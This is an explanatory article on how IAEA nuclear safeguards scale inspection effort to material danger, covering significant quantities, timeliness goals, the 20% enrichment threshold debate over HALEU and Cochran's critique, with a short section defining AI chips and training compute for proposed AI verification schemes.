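# How nuclear inspection effort is scaled to the danger of the material, and whether AI verification could copy it

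## What do nuclear inspectors check, and which materials matter most?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its statute took effect in 1957, and its inspectors made their first field visit in 1962. They count fuel, weigh and sample powders and liquids, put tamper-evident seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. These measures are called safeguards. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and used nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

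Inspectors spend far more effort on a kilogram of separated plutonium than on a kilogram of natural uranium, because a state that took the plutonium would need to do much less work to turn it into a bomb.

### The treaty bargain

Most inspections rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) summarises the treaty's terms. Five parties count as nuclear-weapon states because they had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these states keep their right to civilian nuclear energy, with access to the related trade in equipment and knowledge, and every party undertakes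 to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Much of the equipment used for nuclear power can also serve a weapons programme, so a state's promise not to build weapons needs checking. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards through an agreement with the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but each has voluntarily agreed to let the IAEA choose plants to inspect from a list the state draws up. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of specified items.

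Non-nuclear-weapon states sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or anywhere else under its control. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. Inspectors verify that the material is not used for nuclear explosives, but they are not responsible for reactor safety or for guarding the material. A state may take material out of safeguards for military uses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as naval reactors, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, and the exemption lasts only as long as the use does.

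Paragraph 28 of the template gives the technical objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Nearly every word of that objective affects how inspectors spend their time.

Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for explosives or, in the template's phrase, "for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore do not need to prove that a bomb programme exists, only that material has gone missing without a good explanation. The potential diverter is the state itself, which may control the plant, the records and the people who show the inspectors round. The objective is only to detect diversion. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from seizing its own plutonium, but the hope is that a government which expects exposure will not try. The IAEA concedes that this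 deterrent effect is "essentially non-quantifiable", and that the agency can offer credible but never absolute assurance.

The terms "timely" and "significant" had no numbers attached until the IAEA later set the timeliness goal (the target time for detecting a diversion) and the significant quantity (roughly, the amount of a material from which one explosive device might be made). Most inspection planning is based on these two figures.

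The 1972 text also allows the IAEA to check some materials more closely than others. Under paragraph 6, the IAEA should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle with material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made", and minimise checks on the rest. The stated reason is cost-effectiveness, but the lighter checks must not hamper the IAEA in applying safeguards. This condition matters because the less dangerous materials are the feedstock for the more dangerous ones, and an inspectorate that ignored natural uranium altogether would not know how much of it had gone to a hidden plant.

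### Declared and undeclared material

A state with a comprehensive agreement reports what nuclear material it has, where it is, and each later change. The material it reports is called declared material. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover uranium still in the mine or the ore mill.

The IAEA has three objectives in every state with a comprehensive agreement. It tries to detect the diversion of declared material from declared sites, the secret production or processing of material at those sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, meaning those the state should have reported but did not. The first objective is essentially an audit, in which inspectors compare the state's records with its stock. The third is much harder because inspectors have no records to start from.

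For its first decades, the system was mostly an audit of what states declared. Then the IAEA learned that some states with comprehensive agreements had kept undeclared material at undeclared sites, and in the 1990s it set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The main legal result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts a protocol based on this model gives the IAEA more information about its nuclear industry and access to more places. This shift later led to the state-level approach, in which the IAEA makes an inspection plan for each country.

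In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements. Of those 182, 137 also had additional protocols in force. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the EU still put the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75, with 63 more under evaluation. The broader conclusion therefore covers about two-fifths of the states with comprehensive agreements, and careful inspection of declared plutonium does not by itself raise that share.

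Many states have hardly any nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) describes the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures for states that qualify. This is the crudest way of scaling inspection effort to danger, and the IAEA found that the original version was too lenient. In 2005 its Board approved a stricter text, which restores some of the procedures and excludes any state that has or plans a nuclear facility. Some states kept the old text, and in a report with figures to mid-2025 the IAEA said that it could no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for them.

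### From natural uranium to plutonium

Uranium and plutonium are the elements that matter most. Both come in several isotopes, which are versions of an element with different atomic weights. The important isotopes are fissile, meaning that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split their atoms.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which is fissile, and 99.3% uranium-238, which is not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 after enrichment is called low-enriched, and uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to only a few per cent. The leftover uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, is called depleted. The 20% threshold is administrative, since uranium at 19.9% is physically almost the same as uranium at 20%.

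Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. It forms inside reactors, when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, so every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes some. The plutonium stays locked in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive fission products until someone separates it in a reprocessing plant. There are thus two broad routes from natural uranium to material that a weapon could use. One goes through an enrichment plant and the other through a reactor and then a reprocessing plant. (Thorium, a third element, yields the fissile isotope uranium-233 by way of a reactor, but it plays a small part in the world's nuclear industry.)

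### How the IAEA sorts materials

The IAEA sorts nuclear material by type and category for planning. The type is the element and, for uranium, how enriched it is. There are three categories, based on how far the material is from use in a weapon.

| Category | Materials | What still stands between the material and weapon use |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, uranium-233, and fresh fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium | No further enrichment and no reactor |
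| Irradiated direct-use | The same materials inside used fuel, above all the plutonium in spent reactor fuel | Separation from the fission products |
| Indirect-use | Natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium; thorium | Enrichment, or time in a reactor followed by reprocessing |

The material in one fuel assembly can pass through all three categories. It arrives at the power station as low-enriched uranium, which is indirect-use material. The assembly leaves the reactor containing plutonium, which is irradiated direct-use material. If the operator sends the assembly for reprocessing, the separated plutonium is unirradiated direct-use material. The inspectors' interest rises at each of these two changes, even if nobody has diverted anything. The category depends on the material's current state, so the IAEA has to track the material as it changes.

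The categories are deliberately coarse. All plutonium counts as direct-use unless 80% or more of it is the isotope plutonium-238, so the IAEA treats plutonium from a power reactor's spent fuel the same as plutonium produced for a weapons programme. Older legal texts instead divide material into "source material" (natural and depleted uranium, thorium) and "special fissionable material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and all enriched uranium). They group low-enriched uranium with plutonium, whereas the IAEA's planning categories, which determine how often inspectors visit, group it with natural uranium.

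Neptunium and americium, two by-products of reactor operation, might have some potential for explosive use, but the IAEA's statute does not list them as nuclear material. In 1999 the IAEA's Board considered how much of each existed and what someone could do with it. It judged the proliferation risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil at the time. It therefore chose a light monitoring scheme, based largely on voluntary reports, to check that separated stocks stay too small to pose a significant proliferation risk.

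### Items and bulk

How inspectors can check nuclear material depends on its physical form. Material in item form comes in units that inspectors can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums. Most reactors and fuel stores hold only items. At these sites, inspectors count the items, read their serial numbers, measure some to make sure they are not dummies, and look for signs that anyone has opened them.

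Bulk material is gas, liquid, powder or a mass of small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that are not individually identified. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants all handle it. Inspectors can't account for it by counting, so they have to measure it, and every measurement has an error. An error of 1% on a tonne is ten kilograms. Some material also clings to pipes and filters, where the operator can often only estimate the amount. The difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount found during an inventory is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and at a bulk plant it is rarely zero even when everyone is honest.

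A reprocessing plant produces plutonium in its most usable category and handles it in bulk, the form that is hardest to account for. A reactor holds its plutonium in countable assemblies that are dangerous to approach. The reprocessing plant would get more inspectors because of the material's category alone, and the bulk form also makes each of their conclusions less certain.

### Three meanings of "attractiveness"

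Writers on nuclear security often use "attractive" loosely to describe plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy uses the word formally. It grades the material at its own sites by attractiveness level, from A for assembled weapons down to E, and sets its protection rules accordingly. These rules are domestic, and IAEA inspectors do not use them to plan inspections.

Physical protection uses a separate scale, also divided into "categories". International recommendations and a 1980 convention sort material into Categories I, II and III by type, quantity, enrichment and irradiation, to decide how much protection it needs, such as fences and guards. These measures rely on the state to prevent theft by outsiders or staff, whereas safeguards are meant to detect diversion by the state itself. This difference changes how some materials rank. Spent fuel's intense radiation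 is a strong defence against thieves but a much weaker one against a government with a shielded reprocessing plant. When the IAEA decides how hard to look for diversion, it uses material type and the three categories in the table above.

### The terms for AI

Some proposals would inspect AI development on the model of IAEA safeguards, usually with inspectors counting AI chips and training compute instead of nuclear material. An AI chip is a processor built to do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use thousands of them at once for training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data and goals the developers have set. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The adjusted numbers are called model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them, with suitable hardware and software,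 can run the model. Running the model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

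## How much material counts as one bomb's worth?

The IAEA now defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount varies greatly by material. The 1972 template for safeguards agreements gives no figure for it.

| Material | One SQ | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 8 kg once separated |
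| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | 8 kg if pure |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, 125 kg at 20% |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 380 kg of uranium at 19.75% enrichment, 1.9 tonnes at 4% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | About 71 kg of uranium-235 |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | About 60 kg of uranium-235 if 0.3% remains |
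| Thorium | 20 tonnes | No uranium-235 |

The last column is calculated from the IAEA's values. For plutonium the IAEA counts the whole element, but for enriched uranium it counts only the uranium-235, so the weight of uranium in one SQ depends on the enrichment.

The definition counts 8 kg of plutonium as one bomb's worth because nobody can rule out that a state could build a weapon from it. It doesn't require proof that a particular state could. The Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA wrote between 1988 and 1995 to set how much checking each type of facility needs, similarly assume that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a form fit for a weapon, whatever the IAEA knows about that state's industry.

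The SQ describes how much material a state would have to take to make one bomb. People often mistake it for a critical mass, which the IAEA warns against. A critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that will sustain a chain reaction in a particular physical arrangement, so it varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings. The SQ also allows for processing losses. Some material is always lost when people convert it to metal and shape the metal into parts, because it sticks to vessels or ends up as scrap. The SQ is therefore larger than the amount in the finished device, and evidence that a weapon can contain less than 8 kg of plutonium is not enough to show that the SQ is wrong.

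At each facility, inspectors try to do enough checking to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more between one stocktaking and the next. A state might take a whole SQ at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or remove small amounts that add up to an SQ, which it calls protracted diversion. The IAEA's planners also map the routes by which a state could reach a weapon, and each route ends with one SQ in metallic form. Changing the value of the SQ would therefore change most of the inspection plan, including the number of samples.

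A state can breach its agreement by diverting less than one SQ, however, because the IAEA's definition of diversion has no minimum amount. Secretly taking 2 kg of plutonium for a weapon would be a breach, though inspectors would be less likely to detect it than a larger diversion.

### Where the numbers came from

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts advising the IAEA, spent several years working on these numbers, according to Cochran (2005) in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. It decided that four parts of the safeguards objective needed a number: how much material matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The last two goals conflict, because an inspectorate that treats every small gap in the records as a theft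 will detect more thefts but also accuse more honest operators.

SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging their results, and the IAEA accepted them as such, not as requirements. The values later went into the IAEA's glossary, which first appeared in 1980 and has no legal status. Since the agreements contain no figure, the IAEA could in principle change the SQ without renegotiating them. In practice, states would surely object if a smaller SQ brought them more inspectors.

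### Are the direct-use values too high?

Cochran also mentions an earlier report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that has long researched nuclear weapons. The NRDC called the SQs for direct-use material "not technically valid or defensible" and proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. It argued that the amount a weapon needs depends on the designer's skill and the size of explosion wanted, and that a capable state could manage with much less than the IAEA assumes.

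The objection is awkward for the IAEA because it relies on the IAEA's own definition of an SQ. If a competent designer could make a device from an eighth of an SQ, then the possibility of a device cannot be excluded at that amount, and the SQ should be lowered to match. Processing losses do not justify the present values, because a state would have to lose seven-eighths of its material while making the finished part to account for a factor of eight.

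A better defence of the present values is that the IAEA's definition does not specify how skilled the weapon's designer is. A state building its first weapon without a test would probably want a margin of safety, and the values may be about right for such a state. But the Safeguards Criteria rule out assuming that a state lacks the means to process material for a weapon, and it seems odd to assume the worst about a state's factories but not about its designers.

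The numbers can also be defended on the grounds that they are provisional. If the SQ is only a tool for sharing out inspection effort, the ratios between materials matter more than the absolute values. Dividing the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by the same factor would not change their ranking, but it would greatly increase the work needed to meet the goals. Cochran himself notes that tight resources and resistance from member states already keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

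Measurement sets a harder limit on how small an SQ can be. Cochran estimates that material unaccounted for at reprocessing plants is about 0.5–1% of throughput. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1% plutonium, so a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year separates some 800 kg of plutonium and has a yearly discrepancy of 4–8 kg, or half an SQ to one SQ. If the IAEA adopted the NRDC's factor of eight, the same discrepancy would be four to eight SQs, and at a plant ten times the size it would be forty to eighty. Inspectors relying on material accounts alone could not then meet a goal of detecting the loss of one SQ.

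This justifies not promising to detect very small diversions, but it gives little reason to believe that they are harmless. The SQ has to reflect how much material a weapon needs and also set a target that inspectors can reach, and the dispute is largely about which purpose should take priority when they conflict. The NRDC wants the number to match the physics, even if some plants then fail the test. An inspectorate has an obvious interest in goals it can meet, because it must report each year on whether it met them.

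Cochran points out that a substantially smaller SQ could also significantly change estimates of conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts.

### Three direct-use SQs from one batch of low-enriched uranium

Even if the direct-use values are accepted, the values for the other materials may not be consistent with them. Cochran tests this with 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, exactly one SQ of indirect-use material. He then supposes that a state enriches it further, to 93.5%.

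An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so the amount of product follows from a simple balance:

product = feed × (feed enrichment − tails enrichment) ÷ (product enrichment − tails enrichment)

With tails at 0.2%, this gives 375 × (0.200 − 0.002) ÷ (0.935 − 0.002), or a little under 80 kg, containing about 74 kg of uranium-235. Since one SQ of highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, the state has turned one SQ into about three. Raising the tails to 0.3% makes almost no difference, because less than 1 kg of uranium-235 stays in the tails in either case.

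The same sum gives different answers for other indirect-use materials. One SQ of uranium at 4%, typical of power-reactor fuel, yields about 2.8 direct-use SQs. Ten tonnes of natural uranium yield about two with tails at 0.2%, and only about 1.6 with tails at 0.3%, because much more of the uranium-235 ends up in the waste. (The sum does not apply to depleted uranium and thorium, which matter mainly as material to put in a reactor.)

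One SQ of low-enriched uranium is thus enough for nearly three bombs, by the IAEA's own measure of how much highly enriched uranium one bomb takes. If a state diverted nine-tenths of an SQ of low-enriched uranium, the quantity goal would not require inspectors to detect it, yet the state could enrich the material into more than two and a half direct-use SQs. If every SQ stood for the same end product, the SQ for low-enriched uranium would be closer to 25 kg of uranium-235 than to 75 kg, with some extra for losses in the additional processing.

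One could defend the higher value on the grounds that low-enriched uranium is harder to turn into a bomb. A state would still need an enrichment plant, and running one gives inspectors another chance to catch it. But the IAEA also allows for this difficulty in its timeliness goals, which give inspectors longer to detect the loss of indirect-use material, so the same obstacle is counted twice. Still, one argument for the higher value is that the world's nuclear industry handles low-enriched uranium in very large amounts, and a value of 25 kg would shift inspection effort towards it and away from separated plutonium, contrary to the 1972 template.

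The inconsistency would grow if the IAEA adopted the NRDC's proposal, because the proposal covers only direct-use material. Cochran's 375 kg would still count as one SQ before enrichment, but as about twenty-four afterwards.

### The step at 20%

Cochran's example strictly requires a batch enriched to just below 20%. At 19.9%, the 375 kg count as one SQ of indirect-use material, whereas at 20.0% they count as three SQs of direct-use material.

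This mattered little while few people used uranium close to the line, but many designers of new reactors now want fuel enriched to 19.75%, which allows smaller reactor cores and longer periods between refuelling. The industry calls such fuel high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Some definitions start at 5% and others at 10%, but all stop short of 20%. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026), the US Department of Energy awarded two companies $900 million each in January 2026 to develop domestic HALEU production. One of them, General Matter, plans to seek a licence to produce it in 2027. Future demand is uncertain because many of the reactors are still at the planning or application stage.

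Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *Science* (2024) that the 20% line is in the wrong place. They traced it to the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, under which the United States exported research reactors. In 1954 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how useful different enrichments of uranium would be for weapons. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from the results that uranium enriched to less than 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The Commission still allowed exports up to 20%, partly because reactors running on lower enrichments would cost more, but only in amounts too small to matter for a weapon.

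The original rule therefore limited both enrichment and quantity. After another study in the mid-1960s, the Commission's security rules for American users kept the enrichment limit but dropped the quantity limit, exempting any amount of uranium enriched below 20%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulating civilian plants, used the same 20% threshold in its 1979 rule on physical protection. Kemp and colleagues could not establish why, because the details remain classified. They suggest that regulators saw little danger in the small amounts at any one research reactor, and that the industry representatives advising them expected a future of plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have made this uranium seem a minor worry by comparison. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos for decades, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10% could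 be used in weapons.

A modern reactor core can hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU, so the old reassurance that the amounts are small no longer applies. Kemp and colleagues asked Congress to order a new study by the US weapons laboratories, with independent review. They expected the study to lead to a lower enrichment limit, and on the public evidence they would keep power-reactor fuel below 10–12%. Where operators use higher enrichments in amounts that matter, Kemp and colleagues want Category I physical protection, the highest level, which aims to prevent theft. HALEU currently gets at most Category II, which aims to detect theft early.

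The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. The society thought the article underrated how hard it would be to engineer a weapon from such material, and called the warning that HALEU could leave countries "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory. It also objected that the article both recommended a study and announced its result.

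That last criticism is fair, although Kemp and colleagues did present the 10–12% limit as their judgement on current information. The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from research reactors, which used much less material than the power reactors in question would. The "days away" claim is also too strong for countries with HALEU in general. It could be true only of a state that had already designed a weapon and made every part except the uranium ones.

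The two sides also disagree about who set the threshold. The American Nuclear Society says the international community set the enrichment definitions through the IAEA, and concludes that the United States should not change them alone. Kemp and colleagues say American officials set the threshold for American export and security rules. Both could be right, since other countries may have agreed to a threshold that Washington had already set. Even so, this history makes the threshold look more like a compromise between cost and risk than a technical finding about weapons.

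Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, propose making the compromise explicit by weighing risk against benefit and setting the limit at a point that permits useful reactors and keeps the danger of proliferation acceptable. They found several parts of the argument in *Science* unconvincing, and they think a lower ceiling would do real harm to nuclear technology. Their proposal is sensible, but it requires an agreed estimate of the risk, which the two sides lack.

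Outsiders may never be able to check that estimate. Jill Hruby, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, answered the *Science* article in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025). She noted that the article and its critics had all called for her agency to evaluate the risk. She wrote that it had regularly done so and was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. But the existing reports were largely classified. She also listed the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel as important factors alongside enrichment, which suggests that a single enrichment percentage is a crude guide to the danger.

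In both the American and the international schemes for physical protection, HALEU never reaches Category I, however much of it a site holds. Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since argued in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) that any amount of HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 should get protection similar to Category I. The IAEA counts 20 kg of uranium-235 in this form as only about a quarter of an SQ. Physical protection and safeguards serve different purposes, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

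American regulators have begun to move toward Lyman's position. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules, mostly to reduce the burden on operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes most of the plan but welcomes a provision that would require stronger protection of HALEU against theft. Lyman works for this group, so its praise is not independent support for his argument. The provision itself is stronger support, because the commission was trying to cut security costs and still proposed to raise them for this one fuel.

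A change in American rules on theft would not move the IAEA's line, which inspectors use to count HALEU in the rest of the world. If the IAEA lowered that line to 12%, a reactor core with two tonnes of uranium at 19.75% would go from about 5 SQs to about 16, and inspectors would have to check it more often. But 25 kg of uranium-235 is probably not the right value for this material. The Arms Control Association reports that experts who think a weapon could use uranium at 12% accept that it would need considerably more material than one made with weapons-grade uranium. If they are right, a state with HALEU would need a large quantity but no further enrichment. The IAEA's scheme has no category for such a material, because it pairs small quantities with short deadlines and large quantities with long ones.

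## How soon must a diversion be detected?

For each nuclear material, the IAEA estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It uses that estimate to set the timeliness goal, which is the deadline for detecting the loss of one significant quantity (SQ).

| What the state takes | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
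| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials, unirradiated, in compounds, fuel mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which gives the same conversion times as the 2022 edition. Pure compounds should take closer to one week to convert, and scrap and mixtures closer to three.

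### What the conversion times assume

The IAEA assumes that the state has prepared everything except the nuclear material. The state already has the plants it needs, perhaps in secret. It has tested its processes, for example by making dummy parts from a substitute metal, and it has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. In 2001 the IAEA added the assumption that the state would plan the diversion to keep the risk of discovery low until it had made at least one device.

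Few states could work this fast, so the conversion time is too short for most of them. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon once the metal parts are ready.

Cochran checked the shortest estimate against Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. By his reckoning, the factory at Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained, so it had probably not made enough before that date. The metal took about two days to reach the Los Alamos laboratory, and the last finished parts left by air on 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made those parts in nine days or less.

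Cochran concludes that 7–10 days is reasonable for a state today. The date depends on his estimate of Oak Ridge's output, and a single wartime laboratory is a small sample. But Los Alamos was doing this for the first time, so a modern state could probably work at least as fast. The steps outside the conversion time also took time, since the bomb fell eleven days after the last parts left New Mexico.

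He thinks some of the estimates are too long. Turning a plutonium compound into metal should add only a few days, so he would drop the upper end of the 1–3 week estimate. He would also drop the upper end of the 3–12 month estimate for low-enriched uranium, because a state that had a hidden enrichment plant or converted a declared one might need only weeks to months.

Cochran accepts a conversion time of 1–3 months for irradiated fuel, except in states that run a reprocessing plant. For those states, he would use the conversion time for unirradiated compounds. They could take plutonium that the plant has already separated, and inspectors would probably not notice if the amount was no more than the plant's normal measurement error.

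His own evidence suggests that 1–3 months may be too long for other states as well. He cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which found that a small, crude reprocessing plant could start work four to six months after construction began and deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. Because the IAEA assumes that the plant already exists, only that last week and the 7–10 days for making parts should count, a total of less than three weeks. These figures are for a hypothetical plant, though, and a real one might well run into delays.

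### Why the goal for plutonium is a month

In 2001 the IAEA defined the detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and said it should roughly match the conversion time. The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target detection time for each category of material. Metal and unirradiated compounds belong to the same category, so they share one goal.

The meaning of "approximately" goes back to advice given in the 1970s by SAGSI, the IAEA's expert panel. In a booklet from about 1983, the IAEA explained that it had provisionally set detection times of the same "order of magnitude" as conversion times, meaning a factor of one to three. The one-month goal is three times the slowest conversion estimate for metal, which is the upper limit of that range. For irradiated fuel and indirect-use material, the goal equals the slowest estimate.

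The booklet largely explains the gap for metal, which Cochran calls "puzzling". A full stocktaking at a plant that handles bulk material means stopping production, cleaning out the equipment and, ideally, converting everything inside into a form that inspectors can measure accurately. This often takes more than 7–10 days, so a plant that had to do it every 7–10 days could have no time left for production. The IAEA thought four shutdowns a year was the practical limit and that most operators would resist more than one or two. Between stocktakings, inspectors would have to rely on partial inventories, seals and cameras, and at some larger plants they would have to be present all the time.

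In the same booklet, the IAEA gave its inspection goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium as two to three weeks, rather than a month. James Larrimore, a former IAEA official who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, remembers no change in this goal. He writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the goals of the 1970s lasted 40 years, except that the IAEA later gave itself a year instead of three months for spent fuel in some states. The shorter figure may have been a working target that inspectors rarely met.

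Even monthly checks are expensive. Bragin, Carlson and colleagues, from Australia's safeguards office, report that in 1997 the IAEA spent two and a half times as much on interim inspections, which include the timeliness checks, as on verifying the operators' full stocktakes. They argue that nobody meant the IAEA to apply the goals mechanically, and that the frequency of visits should also depend on factors such as how much material a plant holds and whether it is in countable items. A weekly goal would require about four times as many visits to the same stores as a monthly one, unless cameras or resident inspectors replaced those visits.

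Like the SQ, the timeliness goal is based partly on an estimate of what a weapon-maker could do and partly on how much inspection the inspectors and plant operators can handle.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The timeliness goals are meant for abrupt diversion. Between full stocktakings, inspectors look for it by checking that the stock is still there. The IAEA now also counts the removal of less than one SQ as abrupt if it is a large fraction of the declared stock.

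These interim checks are much less useful against protracted diversion. A state that took 700 g of plutonium a month would have more than 8 kg after a year, but each month's loss would be less than a tenth of an SQ. Inspectors rely on the full stocktaking at the end of the material balance period, usually about a year, to detect such losses. The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility therefore has two parts. The quantity part covers diversion at any speed between two full stocktakings. The timeliness part requires inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody diverted an SQ abruptly during the calendar year.

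In its booklet, the IAEA considered abrupt diversion less likely than slow diversion. It could not see what a state would gain by seizing several SQs at once, since the next stocktaking would reveal the loss and the state could instead legally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Slow diversion could give a state a secret stockpile for an emergency, at a low risk of detection. But the IAEA argued that inspectors do not need to detect slow diversion quickly, because a state would need a long time to collect one SQ this way.

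That last step is doubtful. A slow diverter doesn't have to wait for the whole SQ before starting work. Oak Ridge sent its uranium to Los Alamos in batches over about a year, and by Cochran's dates the laboratory finished the last parts within nine days of receiving enough metal. A state that diverted plutonium in the same way could have its weapon parts ready a week or two after the final theft. If inspectors took stock three months after that, they would detect the diversion on schedule but too late to stop it.

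### Detection and warning

Cochran objects that the month is both too long and too short. It is longer than a state needs to turn metal into weapon parts, and shorter than governments need to stop it by diplomacy. These complaints seem to contradict each other because they concern two different standards. Detection is timely if inspectors discover a loss by their deadline. Warning is timely if other governments then still have enough time to act before the state has its weapon. The length of the warning is:

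warning = conversion time − time until detection

Suppose that inspectors meet every goal but discover each loss on the last permitted day. A state that took metal would have finished the weapon parts 20 to 23 days earlier, and one that took compounds would have finished 9 to 23 days earlier. If a state took spent fuel, inspectors would discover the loss between the day it finished the parts and two months later. For indirect-use material, they could discover it up to nine months after the parts were finished.

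So even meeting the goals in full does not guarantee any warning. A state that knew the inspectors' schedule would probably take the material just after a visit. Even if it chose the day at random, monthly checks would find the loss after about two weeks on average, which is too late for metal.

More frequent visits would solve only part of the problem. Even if inspectors discovered the theft of plutonium metal within the hour, the world would have only 7–10 days to respond, plus whatever time the state needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. In that time the IAEA's staff would have to rule out innocent explanations and report to the Board of Governors, which would then have to report to the UN Security Council. Cochran thinks there would not be time for these reports, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work.

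The difference between detection and warning is clearest in a breakout, when a state openly takes over a plant under safeguards and uses it to make weapon material. Detection is almost immediate, but whether governments can respond in time depends on how much longer the state needs. A centrifuge enrichment plant can reach full production within hours of a change in its setup, as Cochran notes, but enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes much longer.

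Cochran therefore recommends shorter deadlines and less material to inspect. He would set each detection goal at the lower end of the range of conversion times, which means about a week for metal. He would also bar non-nuclear-weapon states from holding an SQ of unirradiated direct-use material, running an enrichment plant, or running a reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger.

Cochran's argument holds for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because no schedule of visits can produce a warning longer than the conversion time. A government that insists on months of warning therefore has to object to the stockpile itself. His case against enrichment plants depends more on the state's circumstances, since inspectors might give months of warning if the state has no hidden plant and no large stock of low-enriched uranium. The ban would also remove part of what non-nuclear-weapon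 states got in return for giving up weapons. Countries such as Japan, which Cochran names as having a reprocessing plant, would have to give up plants that they run under inspection.

The objection is still taught. Teaching slides updated in October 2025 show the IAEA's conversion times and detection goals beside Cochran's estimates (Nuclear Policy 101, 2025).

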